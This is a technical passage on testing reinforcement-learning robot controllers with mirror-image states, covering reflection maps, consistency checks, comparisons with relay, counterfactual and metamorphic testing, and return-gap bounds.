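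Commands, targets and terrain have to be mirrored separately, because they belong to the task and setting the robot's joints doesn't change them. The ground has to be reflected along with the grid of heights. Otherwise the controller receives a map of a step on its right while the step is still on its left. The state also includes anything else the simulator stores between time steps, such as the internal state of the motors or a push still under way. If the simulator randomises the robot's build and has moved some mass to the left, the mirrored robot needs that mass on the right.

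Some entries, such as contact labels and inertias, aren't arrows or angles. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues used data from a four-legged robot, with 16 possible labels for which feet touch the ground. Reflection replaces "only the left front foot" with "only the right front foot", so the labels need their own lookup table. Four labels stay the same because each left foot and the right foot beside it are either both on the ground or both off it. The other 12 form six pairs that swap. Some observations, such as those of Gymnasium's humanoid, also include inertias. An inertia matrix transforms like an orientation, so its xy and yz entries change sign and its xz entry doesn't.

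#### Gait clocks

A controller with a gait clock receives a phase φ that runs from 0 to 1 over each cycle and then starts again. If the left foot steps in the first half and the right foot in the second, the mirrored robot has to be half a cycle further on:

φ becomes φ + 0.5, minus 1 if the result reaches 1.

For the two-legged robot Cassie, Abdolhosseini and colleagues used a cycle of 0.8 seconds, so the shift is 0.4 seconds. Many controllers receive sin 2πφ and cos 2πφ in place of φ, and shifting by half a cycle changes the sign of both. Without the shift, the legs would be in one half of the cycle and the clock in the other, and even an otherwise equivariant controller might stumble.

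#### Stacked histories

A controller may also receive earlier observations. The football controller of Wang and colleagues receives the current observation and the 50 from the past second. Each observation contains the ball's position, a flag for whether the camera has detected the ball, the centre of the goal and the direction the goal faces. The tester has to reflect all 51 observations and keep them in order. Reflecting only the latest one would make the ball appear to jump across the robot's path. Wang and colleagues also simulate the delay between taking an image and reporting the ball's position, so the tester also has to reflect any measurements not yet reported to the controller.

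A tester might also avoid placing the ball straight ahead of the robot, on the line to the goal. That state is close to its own mirror image, and Wang and colleagues report that their robot succeeded less often there because it struggled to choose a kicking foot.

#### Normalisers

Most training code normalises each entry of an observation before it reaches the network, subtracting an average and dividing by a spread, both computed from the training data. Suppose a controller drifted slightly to the left in training, so that its sideways velocity has an average of 0.1 and a spread of 0.2. A velocity of 0.3 then reaches the network as (0.3 − 0.1)/0.2 = 1, and the mirrored velocity of −0.3 reaches it as −2. If the tester reflected the normalised value instead, the network would receive −1, which corresponds to a velocity of −0.1 rather than −0.3.

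The tester should therefore reflect the state first and then normalise it with the averages and spreads from training. The normaliser must stay fixed during the test, or the mirrored states would gradually change the controller. Abdolhosseini and colleagues recommend computing the averages and spreads from the training states and their mirror images together, which makes the normaliser symmetric. This advice is for training a controller. In a finished controller the normaliser is part of π, so replacing it would mean testing a different controller.

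#### Memory

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next as its memory. Training decides what these numbers mean, so nobody has a table of which to swap and which to negate. The tester can rebuild the memory instead:

1. Record every observation from the start of the run up to the state s.
2. Reset the network's memory to its starting value.
3. Feed the network the mirror image of each observation in order, and discard the actions it produces.
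4. Put the simulator in M(s) and let the controller take over.

If the network also receives its previous action, it should get the mirror image of the action from the original run, because the mirrored action is the one in the reflected history. In a long run, replaying only the last stretch may be enough. The tester can check this by replaying that stretch from two different starting memories and seeing whether the results match.

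The same problem arises wherever one network passes a learned summary to another. The route planner in Hoeller's system receives a compressed description of the scene from a perception network. This description has no known mirror image, so the tester has to reflect the original sensor data and compress them again. Wang's controller also compresses its one-second history into 64 numbers, but it recomputes them at each step, so the tester only has to reflect the history.

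### Checking the map

Applying M twice should return exactly the original state. If M is written as a list of swaps and signs, this means that when entry 5 takes its value from entry 9, entry 9 has to take its value from entry 5, with the same sign. The check is quick and catches typing errors, but it misses any mistake that cancels out when M is applied twice. For example, if the tester forgets to negate ωz, or both sideways hips, the check still passes.

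Comparing foot positions is a better way to check the joints. The tester sets the simulator to s and records the right foot's position, then sets the simulator to M(s) and records the left foot's position. The two should be the same except for the sign of y. In the biped above, forgetting to flip the signs of the sideways hips would put both feet in the wrong place. The tester can also check the observations by comparing the simulator's observation in M(s) with the reflected observation from s.

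Neither comparison covers masses and forces. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues give a test for the masses, based on the generalised mass matrix, which relates the accelerations of a robot to the forces that cause them. Write H(q) for this matrix in pose q, and G for the matrix of swaps and signs that reflects the speeds. For a symmetric robot,

H(M(q)) = G H(q) G.

Many simulators can output H, so this test doesn't require the robot to move. But a robot can pass it and still have a stronger motor on one side, for example. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues therefore separately require the forces that move the robot to be mirror images.

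The most complete check tests the symmetry condition f(M(s), M(a)) = M(f(s, a)). The tester runs the simulator for one step from s with action a and one step from M(s) with action M(a), then compares the second result with the mirror image of the first. The two steps should also give the same reward. Zhen and colleagues verified the symmetry of their six tasks by hand, but a program can run this comparison on thousands of states. The states should have no zeros and no matching legs, because a wrong sign on a zero or a failure to swap matching legs would go unnoticed. The tester should use random actions and switch off any random noise. The comparison should treat the quaternions (w, x, y, z) and (−w, −x, −y, −z) as equal because they describe the same orientation.

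Even with a correct map, the two results rarely agree to the last digit. Computers round, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which changes when the legs swap places. Contacts add more error, because a simulator often finds contact forces by successive approximation and stops when the answer is close enough, which can leave the two simulations with slightly different forces. Testing the robot in mid-air avoids the contact error and allows a stricter comparison.

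Real mistakes cause much larger differences than rounding does. Suppose the tester forgets to change the sign of a torque of 5 newton metres at a joint with a moment of inertia of 0.5 kg m². The torque is then wrong by 10 newton metres, and after a step of 0.008 seconds the joint's speed is wrong by about 0.16 radians per second, which is many orders of magnitude more than the rounding error in double precision. If the difference is too large to come from rounding or the contact solver, either the map is wrong or the two sides of the model differ.

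Small errors grow over many steps. A body balancing on its feet behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, in which a small deviation grows as e^(t√(g/l)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the height of the pendulum. If l is one metre, the deviation grows about 23-fold every second, so an error of 10⁻¹² reaches about 0.08 after eight seconds, the length of a full run of the walker. In a simulator that works to seven significant digits, the initial error is nearer 10⁻⁷ and reaches the same size in a little over four seconds. Footsteps add to the error, because a foot that lands one time step earlier in one of the runs produces a sudden difference in speed between them.

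The estimate applies when the tester replays a fixed list of mirrored actions, with nothing to correct the deviation. Divergence over a long replay is therefore not evidence of a mistake, and the comparison is most useful over one step or a few. For a full run, the tester can start the mirrored controller πᴹ in M(s), where it should on average earn the same reward as π does from s. If the robot regularly falls under πᴹ but not under π, the tester should look for a fault in the map or the model before concluding that π is at fault.

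### Other mirrors

Zhen and colleagues distinguish two types of reflection. An axial reflection changes the signs of values without swapping any of them. Their example is the cart-pole, a cart on a straight track that has to keep a pole upright. Reflecting it across a vertical line changes the signs of the pole's angle θ, its rate of turning ω, the cart's velocity v and the push a. The full state also includes the cart's position, which changes sign if zero marks the middle of the track. If zero marked one end, changing the sign would put the cart off the track.

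A bilateral reflection changes the signs in the same way and then swaps the left and right parts of the body, so the body must have matching halves. Zhen and colleagues studied six tasks. Three are versions of the cart-pole and have axial reflections. The other three, two planar walkers and a four-legged ant, have bilateral reflections.

Some robots have more than one plane of symmetry. Many four-legged robots look much the same from the front and the back, so a tester can also reflect the state across the plane x = 0. Applying both reflections gives a half turn about the vertical axis. The table gives the signs for each, using the same rules as before.

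| | Left-right | Front-back | Half turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | (vx, −vy, vz) | (−vx, vy, vz) | (−vx, −vy, vz) |
| Angular velocity | (−ωx, ωy, −ωz) | (ωx, −ωy, −ωz) | (−ωx, −ωy, ωz) |
| Quaternion | (w, −x, y, −z) | (w, x, −y, −z) | (w, −x, −y, z) |
| Legs that change places | Left with right | Front with hind | Diagonally opposite |

Each operation undoes itself, and applying any two different ones in succession has the same effect as applying the third. Together with doing nothing, they form the Klein four-group. Hoeller and colleagues used this group to turn each recorded state of their robot into four. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues note that a group of n elements yields n − 1 extra minutes of data for each minute recorded, so the four-legged robot Solo provides three extra minutes. A tester gets three test states, instead of one, from each state that the controller handles well.

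The front-back mirror has stricter requirements than the left-right one. It turns a knee that bends backwards into one that bends forwards, so a robot whose knees all bend the same way has this symmetry only if its joints can bend both ways. The task must also be symmetric. Mirroring makes a robot that was walking forwards walk backwards, which a reward for moving towards positive x would penalise. If the robot follows a command or a target instead, the tester can reflect that along with the body.

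Angles also need more care with the front-back mirror. The left-right mirror changes the sign of both the robot's heading and the direction of a target. The front-back mirror still changes a heading ψ to −ψ, because a heading describes a rotation of the body. But it changes a target's direction from β to π − β, because that direction describes an arrow. For example, a target straight ahead, at β = 0, should move to straight behind the robot, but the left-right rule would leave it in front.

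## How mirrored states differ from other test states

A mirrored state is one kind of counterfactual state, which a tester creates by setting the simulator's variables to see what the controller would do there. The physics, the reward and the controller's weights stay the same. If the robot does worse in a counterfactual state, either the state is harder or the controller handles it badly. Symmetry guarantees that a mirrored state is no harder than the original, so worse performance there means that the controller handles it badly.

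It matters which variables the tester sets. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied controllers that play video games from the screen. They moved objects inside the game and let the game draw the resulting picture. They call editing only the pixels a distortion, because the game itself stays the same. A "semantics-preserving" change alters the game but keeps the meaning of the scene, and they give a reflection across a line of symmetry as an example. A "fat-hand" change accidentally alters something else that matters.

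An incomplete reflection can easily become a fat-hand change. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues reflected the bricks alone in one version of a scene, and the bricks, ball and paddle together in another. Only the second version can be a mirrored state. In the first, a gap in the wall moves to the other side while the ball stays where it was, so the best move may be different. (They were comparing maps of which parts of the screen influenced the network, and neither reflection produced a mirrored map.)

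### Counterfactual explanations and training data

Researchers also use "counterfactual state" for a type of explanation. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines it as a state minimally changed so that the controller chooses a different action. A neural network draws the changed state, such as a slightly altered Space Invaders screen on which the controller would shoot. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) examined whether such pictures help non-experts recognise a flawed controller and concluded that they are useful. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveyed the field and found that there were still few methods for generating such explanations.

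To explain a decision, a researcher picks a different action and searches for a nearby state that leads to it, whereas a tester picks the state and observes the action. A mirrored state would usually make a poor explanation because reflection changes many of the state's numbers at once and may not change the controller's action in an informative way.

Mirrored test states also differ from counterfactual training data. *PhoneBot* added mirrored copies of experience to its training set, which a program computed from steps the robot had taken. The copies describe steps it never took. Training on these copies changes the controller, whereas testing it on mirrored states does not. If a controller has trained on mirrored copies, mirrored states are no longer new to it, and the test mainly checks whether that training worked.

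### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues sort test states by which controllers enter them. A state is reachable if at least one controller, starting from the usual starts, enters it with a probability above some small threshold. A reachable state is on-policy if the controller under test enters it with such a probability, and off-policy if only other controllers do. Unreachable states are valid states that no controller enters with such a probability. Witty and colleagues call good performance in off-policy states interpolation and in unreachable states extrapolation.

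An unreachable state can still be a fair test. In one example, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed starting cell and must move one column right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can never get to the top-left corner, but if a tester puts it there, it can still reach the goal.

Their 2018 study is an early test of both types of state. It used Amidar, the line-filling video game, in which the player also has to avoid five enemies. Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways: they had the controller take 10 or 20 random actions, they let it take over from another trained controller, or they let it take over from one of four people who had each played 30 games. For the unreachable states, they wrote their own version of the game and made five types of change before play began:

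- removing between one and four enemies;
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path;
- adding a line to the grid;
- filling in between one and four lines;
- starting the player somewhere else.

Reward fell tenfold when one line was already filled in, but that figure comes from a single pair of runs chosen as an illustration. The full experiments had similar results. Filling in lines and moving the player harmed performance the most. The controller mostly stood still and often lost without completing a line.

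Controllers trained on the altered versions for comparison earned 94 per cent of the normal reward with an added line, 90 per cent with a new starting place, 77 per cent with filled lines and 74 per cent with a shifted enemy, but only 14 per cent with missing enemies. The last figure is strange, since fewer enemies should make the game easier. Perhaps training went badly on that version. If so, a low score from such a controller isn't good evidence that a state is hard.

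Training for longer slightly reduced performance in the altered games. Beginning each training game with 50 random actions helped most, almost doubling the reward in games begun from human starts and in all five types of altered game.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this approach to more than 30 Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. Most of their changes make a game easier. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars that a chicken has to avoid stand still. To confirm that the changes were fair, they had people play 15 of the games before and after a change. Scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. The most robust of the standard controllers tested on those games lost more than half of its performance in ten of the 15. However, many of these changes alter how the game works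 from then on. A mirrored state leaves the rules unchanged, so changed rules can't explain a controller's failure there.

### Starting from another controller's run

In 2023, Lan and colleagues called their takeover test "relay evaluation" and the controller that runs first a "stranger". They applied the test to 160 controllers, trained with four algorithms on four simulated bodies. They counted a state as controllable if it lay on a high-return run with at least 500 of the 1,000 steps left. To pass, the new controller had to keep the robot up for another 500 steps.

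The table gives failure rates, in per cent, for takeovers between controllers trained with the same algorithm. The numbers in brackets are the strangers' own failure rates. "Robust PPO" refers to two variants of PPO trained against small, deliberately harmful errors in the observations.

| Body | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0 (0.92) | 60.5 (0.62) | 81.6 (3.91) | 77.0 (0.12) |
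| Walker | 26.9 (0.78) | 36.9 (0.31) | 70.1 (0.00) | 76.2 (0.64) |
| Hopper (one leg) | 32.6 (0.37) | 19.8 (0.53) | 56.5 (0.85) | 39.5 (0.01) |
| Ant (four legs) | 2.7 (0.63) | 10.0 (1.11) | 3.5 (1.03) | 3.8 (1.26) |

Training against errors in the observations didn't solve the problem. When both versions of PPO took over from the same strangers, which were also PPO controllers, the robust version reduced the failure rate from 81.6 to 63.2 per cent for humanoids and from 56.5 to 36.8 per cent for hoppers, but raised it from 70.1 to 75.1 per cent for walkers. Korkmaz argues in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of training also makes a controller's estimates of value less consistent and harms its ability to generalise.

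Most failures came soon after the takeover. SAC humanoids that took over from other SAC humanoids failed in about 21 per cent of cases within 50 steps, 31 per cent within 100 and 38 per cent within 500. To check that the simulator wasn't ending runs too readily, Lan and colleagues let the humanoids carry on after a supposed fall. Even then, 31 per cent of the takeovers earned a return below 500, compared with a normal return of about 2,800 over the same period.

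The failure rate also depends on which strangers are used. SAC humanoids failed in 38 per cent of takeovers from other SAC controllers but in 83.8 per cent of takeovers from robust PPO controllers. When the strangers were SAC controllers trained with randomly chosen settings, the rate was 16.6 per cent, possibly because some of them ran more slowly. A relay result therefore reflects both the controller and the strangers chosen, whereas a mirrored-state test uses the controller's own states.

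As in Amidar, training from more varied starting states helped. Lan and colleagues began most training runs from states that the controller had visited earlier in training, which cut the SAC humanoids' failure rate against other SAC controllers from 38 to 5.8 per cent.

A recent successor, *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tests whether robot-arm controllers can finish a task after something has gone wrong partway through, such as a lost grip. It uses 2,000 such situations. One controller, UnifoLM, succeeded in 98.83 per cent of ordinary tests but only 48 per cent of these. Part of this gap arises because the paper excluded easy cases, keeping only situations in which four controllers, including UnifoLM, succeeded in 2 to 18 of their 20 combined attempts.

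On one of the two simulated platforms, controllers recovered in only 15 to 20 per cent of situations taken from their own failed runs, while other controllers recovered in 58 to 70 per cent of the same situations. The other controllers' success shows that many of these situations were recoverable, although some difference is expected because the situations came from one controller's failures.

### Where a mirrored state belongs

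Whether a mirrored state is reachable depends on the usual starting states. These are symmetric if a starting state and its mirror image are equally likely. Gymnasium's planar walker has symmetric starting states because it begins upright and the random noise has the same range for both legs.

Let dₜ(s; π) be the probability that controller π is in state s after t steps. We want to show that the mirrored controller πᴹ is in M(s) with the same probability:

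dₜ(M(s); πᴹ) = dₜ(s; π).

At t = 0 this is just the symmetry of the starts. Suppose it holds at step t. In M(s), the mirrored controller takes the action M(π(s)), so its probability of being in M(s′) one step later is

dₜ₊₁(M(s′); πᴹ) = Σ dₜ(M(s); πᴹ) P(M(s′) | M(s), M(π(s))),

where the sum runs over all states s. We can remove M from the first factor by assumption and from the second by the symmetry of the environment. This leaves Σ dₜ(s; π) P(s′ | s, π(s)), which is dₜ₊₁(s′; π). The equality therefore holds at every step. (For a robot with continuous states, any exact state has probability zero, so the argument applies to small regions instead.)

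If π reaches s, πᴹ reaches M(s) equally often, so M(s) is reachable. M(s) is also controllable in Lan's sense, because mirroring a successful run through s gives a successful run through M(s) with the same return and the same number of steps left.

Whether M(s) is on-policy depends on π. An equivariant controller is identical to its mirrored version, so it visits M(s) as often as s. Even an equivariant controller that gallops leads with each foot equally often over many runs from symmetric starts. M(s) can be off-policy only if the controller is lopsided, and even then it may not be, because a runner with a slight limp still passes close to the mirrored pose half a stride later. The tester can measure how new M(s) is by its distance from the nearest state in the controller's ordinary runs.

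#### When the starts are not symmetric

With asymmetric starts, M(s) is still as solvable as s, but it may no longer be reachable.

A controller often reaches roughly the mirror image of its starting state during an ordinary run. If every run begins with the left foot forward, the controller can usually take a step and continue from roughly the mirrored pose. Similarly, a gait clock that always starts at zero makes the starts asymmetric even if the robot stands perfectly straight, because the mirrored clock would start at 0.5, but the clock reaches 0.5 half a cycle later.

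In other cases, no controller can reach the mirrored state from the usual starts. If the target is always on the robot's left and never moves, no run from those starts contains a state with the target on the right, so the test measures extrapolation. The mirrored state also falls outside Lan's formal definition of a controllable state, which requires a run from the usual starts, although the mirrored controller could still do the task from there. A failure in such a state has less bearing on how the robot will perform in its usual task, where that state never occurs.

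### Comparing ways to generate test states

The table compares mirrored states with four other ways to test a controller away from its usual path.

| Method | Physically plausible? | Known to be solvable? | Main cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the state | Not always | No | Almost none | Wide, with many useless states |
| Adversarial errors in the observation | The state is, but the observation may not be | The true state is, but the controller gets false information | A search for each controller | Close to the usual states |
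| Human starts | Yes | If the person went on to succeed | People's time and a way to control the robot | Whatever people happen to do |
| Stranger controllers | Yes | If the stranger went on to succeed | Training the strangers | The strangers' styles of movement |
| Mirrored states | Yes, in a symmetric environment | Yes, if the original run succeeded | Writing and checking the reflection map | One new state for each old one |

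#### Plausibility and solvability

Even moderate noise can produce an impossible pose. Suppose a robot with straight legs one metre long has a foot on the ground 0.4 radians in front of the hip. If noise moves the leg back by 0.1 radians, the foot ends up 3.4 centimetres below the ground, and the simulator pushes it out with a force that would not act on a real robot. Reflection preserves all distances, so if the ground is also symmetric and no foot is underground in s, none is underground in M(s).

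Adding noise to the actions avoids this problem, since the simulator produces the state. But after 20 random actions a robot may already be falling. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) measured how often it is unclear whether a state can be solved in four simple video games. They generated difficult states with two automatic methods and gave each state to 15 strong controllers. The share of states that at least one controller passed ranged from 38 to about 90 per cent, depending on the game and the method. They suspect that many of the rest were unsolvable. Passing only meant surviving for ten steps, so a controller that passed might still have been bound to fail soon afterwards.

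States taken from other controllers or people come with better evidence than mirrored states that failure is avoidable. Witty and colleagues took their human starts from step 900 or earlier in games that lasted more than 1,000 steps, so each player had survived for at least another 100 steps. In *RoboRecover*, operators created difficult situations by remote control and then had to complete the task themselves. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sampled its test starts from the runs of a separately trained controller to make sure that they were reachable. This is a weaker guarantee, because a controller can also reach a state from which it is about to fail.

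A mirrored state needs no such helper, because the original run is the evidence.

#### Cost and coverage

Most of the computation in relay evaluation goes into training the other controllers that supply the test states. Lan and colleagues trained one SAC controller for three million simulator steps. Testing another controller on 500 of its states, for 500 steps each, takes at most 250,000 steps, a twelfth as many. Betten and colleagues found that the computation needed to choose test states grows in proportion to the number of controllers used to check them. A mirrored-state test needs only the tested controller's own runs and its runs from the mirrored states. Writing the reflection map takes some work, but the same map can be used for every controller with the same robot, task, observations and actions.

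A mirrored state can also be much further from the original than a slightly perturbed state. In the seven-joint biped, reflection changes the angle of the left forward hip from −0.40 to 0.25 radians. That change is 130 times the largest noise Gymnasium adds to a joint angle in its walker's starting state.

The main weakness of mirrored states is their limited coverage. With a single mirror, 500 original states give at most 500 new ones, and these have much in common with the originals. If a humanoid always runs with its torso upright, it is upright in all the mirrored states too, so the test can't show what would happen if it had to run from a crouch. The test also can't reveal a weakness that affects both sides equally. An equivariant controller would do equally well from a state s and its mirror image M(s), but could still fail most of the time when taking over from unfamiliar controllers.

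Mirroring can be combined with other ways of collecting test states. If a separately trained controller or a person has shown that a state is solvable, its mirror image is solvable too, so a tester can double a collection of such states without training another controller.

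## How to judge the controller in the mirrored state

After the controller has run from the mirrored state, the tester has to decide whether it did well enough. A fall is easy to recognise, but it is only a fault if the controller could have avoided it. Software testers call the difficulty of judging whether a result is correct the oracle problem. According to *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use* by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the problem arises when no procedure for deciding correctness exists, or when one exists but is too difficult or resource-intensive to use. For a robot, the ideal oracle would be the best possible return from the state, but nobody knows how to compute that for a realistic body.

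This problem is not rare. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) tested a well-trained controller for a simulated moon lander, then searched for ways to avoid crashing in the states where it had crashed. At least half of the crashes were unavoidable, so reporting every crash as a fault would have been wrong at least half the time.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

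Metamorphic testing checks a program without a known correct answer by comparing two of its runs. Zhou and colleagues use the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network of two-way links. Checking a single answer is hard, but swapping the start and the destination shouldn't change the length of the path. If the program returns 14 in one direction and 15 in the other, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the true length.

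Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *MDPMORPH*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program, Rᵢ is a relation between two inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. The test oracle reports a fault whenever the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs don't satisfy Rₒ.

Zhou and colleagues propose symmetry as a general source of such relations. They tested the face recognition functions of MATLAB, OpenCV and Facebook with photographs and their mirror images. Human faces are roughly symmetric, so flipping a photograph shouldn't affect whether the software finds a face, but all three systems violated this relation. They also describe tests in which researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering rotated the simulated world around an autonomous drone. The drone should have behaved the same whether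 it was heading north or south, but in some tests it flew into an obstacle.

In a mirrored-state test, the two inputs are s and M(s), and the natural output to compare is the expected return. A perfect controller must get the same expected return from both, so any difference between a learned controller's two returns gives some indication of how far it is from perfect.

### What a difference in return proves

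The return gap is the expected return from a state minus the expected return from its mirror image, under the same controller:

return gap = V(s; π) − V(M(s); π)

The best achievable return from s is at least what π earns there, and it is the same for M(s), as value iteration showed earlier. So

V*(M(s)) = V*(s) ≥ V(s; π).

Subtracting V(M(s); π) from both ends gives

V*(M(s)) − V(M(s); π) ≥ V(s; π) − V(M(s); π).

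The left side is the controller's shortfall in the mirrored state, or how far its return is below that of the best possible controller. The right side is the return gap, so a tester can measure a lower bound on the shortfall without knowing V*.

Suppose a humanoid earns 2,800 over the next 500 steps from s but falls early from M(s) and earns only 300. The return gap is 2,500, so the controller falls at least 2,500 short in M(s). If the best possible return happened to be 3,200, the true shortfall would be 2,900. The missing 400 is the controller's shortfall in s, which the comparison can't detect. In general,

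return gap = shortfall in M(s) − shortfall in s.

This version also covers negative gaps. If the controller earns 500 more from M(s) than from s, it must fall at least 500 short of the best possible return from s. The test can therefore expose a fault in a state that the controller visits often.

Almost any learned controller is slightly suboptimal in almost every state, so a return gap of 5 points out of 2,800 proves a flaw too small to need fixing. The tester should decide before the test how large a gap matters, or use a simpler criterion such as whether the robot is still upright after 500 steps.

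### Easier states and equally difficult ones

Eniser and colleagues developed a similar argument for pairs of states in which one is easier than the other. They call a state a bug if the controller's probability of failing from it is higher than the lowest probability that any controller could achieve. (The word refers to a poor decision somewhere after that state, not to a programming error.) Let F(s; π) be the probability that π fails from s, and F*(s) the lowest possible. If t is easier than s but π fails more often from t, then

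F(t; π) > F(s; π) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t),

so t is a bug. In one of their three tasks, a car drives along a two-lane highway, and removing another car from the road ahead makes the state easier. A controller that gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic must have made an avoidable mistake. For the moon lander, they lowered the ground to give it more time, and for a two-legged walker they smoothed the terrain.

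The highway was simple enough that every bug could be computed exactly. On average, this method found 553.2 of the 588.7 bugs among the test states.

If the failure condition is symmetric, a state and its mirror image are equally difficult, so F*(s) = F*(M(s)). The same chain of inequalities then applies with M(s) in place of t, and also with the two states exchanged. A real difference in either direction therefore exposes a bug. When one state is easier than the other, a tester learns nothing if the controller fails only the harder one, because that is expected.

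A mirrored state can also be far from the original and still no harder. Eniser and colleagues recommend making only small changes, because a good controller is unlikely to fail in a state that is much easier than one it can handle. But small changes keep the test close to the original state.

The formal definition of an easier state is stricter than the argument requires. Any setting of the simulator's random numbers that allows a controller to succeed from s must also allow some controller to succeed from t. In a noisy simulator, a mirrored state meets this definition only if the tester also reflects the noise, turning a gust from the left into a gust from the right. The inequalities use only probabilities, so the noise doesn't need to be reflected for them to hold, as long as gusts from both sides are equally likely.

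Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a number. They worked on planning problems without randomness, in which a controller has to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. A dominance function D(s, t) gives a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper t is than s under the best possible plans. If c(s) is the cost of the controller's own plan from s, then t is a bug whenever

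c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t).

If the lowest possible cost from t is at least 3 units below that from s, a controller that incurs the same cost from both has wasted at least 3 units in t. A negative D(s, t) is also useful. Suppose t contains an obstacle that s doesn't, and avoiding it adds at most 2 units to the lowest possible cost, so D(s, t) = −2. A controller whose cost is 5 units higher from t than from s must then have wasted at least 3 units in t.

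For a mirrored pair, D is 0 in both directions, so the criterion reduces to whether the controller's cost is higher from one state than from the other. A negative D could allow for a robot whose two sides don't quite match. Eisenhut and colleagues' program derives D automatically from a formal description of the planning problem. A physics simulator doesn't provide such a description, but the reflection map gives D = 0 without it.

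### What the testing tools compare

None of the recent testing tools for learned controllers runs a controller from a state and then from its mirror image.

*MDPMORPH* includes nine metamorphic relations. Six of them change the starting state slightly, by adding noise, shifting it or scaling it, and require the controller to choose nearly the same action or end up in nearly the same final states. Two require repeated runs from the same start to produce similar states and similar rewards. The last requires a longer run to earn more than a shorter one. Li, Zheng and colleagues damaged trained networks, for example by shuffling weights or switching off a layer, and checked how often the relations detected the damage. A relation detected 84 per cent of the damaged networks on average across the nine relations and three simulated tasks.

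Each relation needs a similarity threshold, and the tool sets these thresholds so that the original controller never violates them. This treats the original as correct, so the tool can only detect later versions that behave differently. A lopsided controller would pass as long as it stayed lopsided in the same way. The return gap doesn't need a reference version, because the symmetry of the task determines what the difference should be.

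The LEGIBLE method, from Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), comes closer to mirroring. It extracts simple rules from a controller's behaviour, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food there", then generalises each rule to equivalent situations. In Pac-Man it rotates the rules by quarter turns, and in a set of driving tasks it swaps the left and right lanes, which is a reflection. It then makes the controller follow the new rules during ordinary runs. If the return rises significantly, the controller had learned the right decision for one direction but not for the others.

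In six versions of Pac-Man, between 8 and 16 per cent of the rule sets exposed a weakness of this kind, compared with at most 4 per cent of randomly generated rule sets. When the controller obeyed a selection of the useful rules, its average return in the smallest version rose from 1,024 to 1,269, while training for twice as long gave 1,018. In the driving tasks, however, random rules exposed more weaknesses than the symmetric ones in three of the five tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not fit those tasks well. For example, swapping the lanes would be invalid if the controller were rewarded for staying in the right-hand lane.

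LEGIBLE reflects decisions rather than starting states, so it can only find weaknesses in situations that arise in ordinary runs.

Gross and colleagues used *Gimitest* to repeat the easier-state method on the cart-pole. They made states easier by reducing the pole's angle and found more than 100 bugs, typically at large or negative starting angles and positions. The cart-pole is left-right symmetric, so a concentration of bugs at negative angles might mean that the controller was worse on one side. They didn't compare mirrored pairs, which would have shown whether it was.

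A tester can easily misjudge whether reducing the pole's angle makes a state easier. If the pole leans to the right but is swinging quickly to the left, moving it closer to upright gives the cart less time to catch it on the other side. Reflecting the state reverses the signs of both the angle and the angular velocity, so the tester doesn't have to rely on intuition about difficulty.

### Comparing actions and comparing returns

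A tester can also compare what the controller does in the two states, without running the simulator. The action gap is the distance between the action taken in the mirrored state and the mirror image of the action taken in the original:

action gap = ‖π(M(s)) − M(π(s))‖

For the seven-joint biped, the mirrored torques at the left and right knees were 15 and 8 newton metres. If the controller applied 12 newton metres at both knees in the mirrored state and matched the mirrored action at every other joint, the action gap would be √(3² + 4²) = 5 newton metres. When motors differ greatly in strength, dividing each difference by the motor's range keeps the strongest motors from dominating the gap. If the controller samples its actions from a distribution, the test has to compare the two distributions, or at least their means.

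An equivariant controller has an action gap of zero everywhere, so its return gap is also zero. When the action gap is not zero, one gap can be large while the other is small.

A large action gap is harmless if the controller's action works as well as the mirrored one. Suppose somebody pushes a standing robot from behind while its left foot is slightly ahead. The robot could catch itself by stepping with either foot, but its controller always uses the left. In the mirrored state, the right foot is slightly ahead and the mirrored action would be a step with the right foot, but the controller steps with the left again. The action gap is large because nearly every joint in both legs moves differently than it would in the mirrored action. If both steps restore the robot's balance equally well, the return gap is zero.

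A small action gap can lead to failure if the movement is unstable. Suppose a runner's sideways error doubles with every step unless it moves its foot to compensate, and each centimetre of foot movement takes a centimetre off the next error. When the error is one centimetre to the left, the controller moves the foot by 11 millimetres, which leaves an error of 20 − 11 = 9 millimetres. When the same error is to the right, it moves the foot by only 9 millimetres, which leaves an error of 11 millimetres. The action gap is just 2 millimetres. If the controller always corrects in the same proportions, errors to the left shrink by a tenth at each step and errors to the right grow by a tenth. After 32 steps, or eight seconds at four steps a second, the error to the left is about a third of a millimetre and the error to the right is 21 centimetres.

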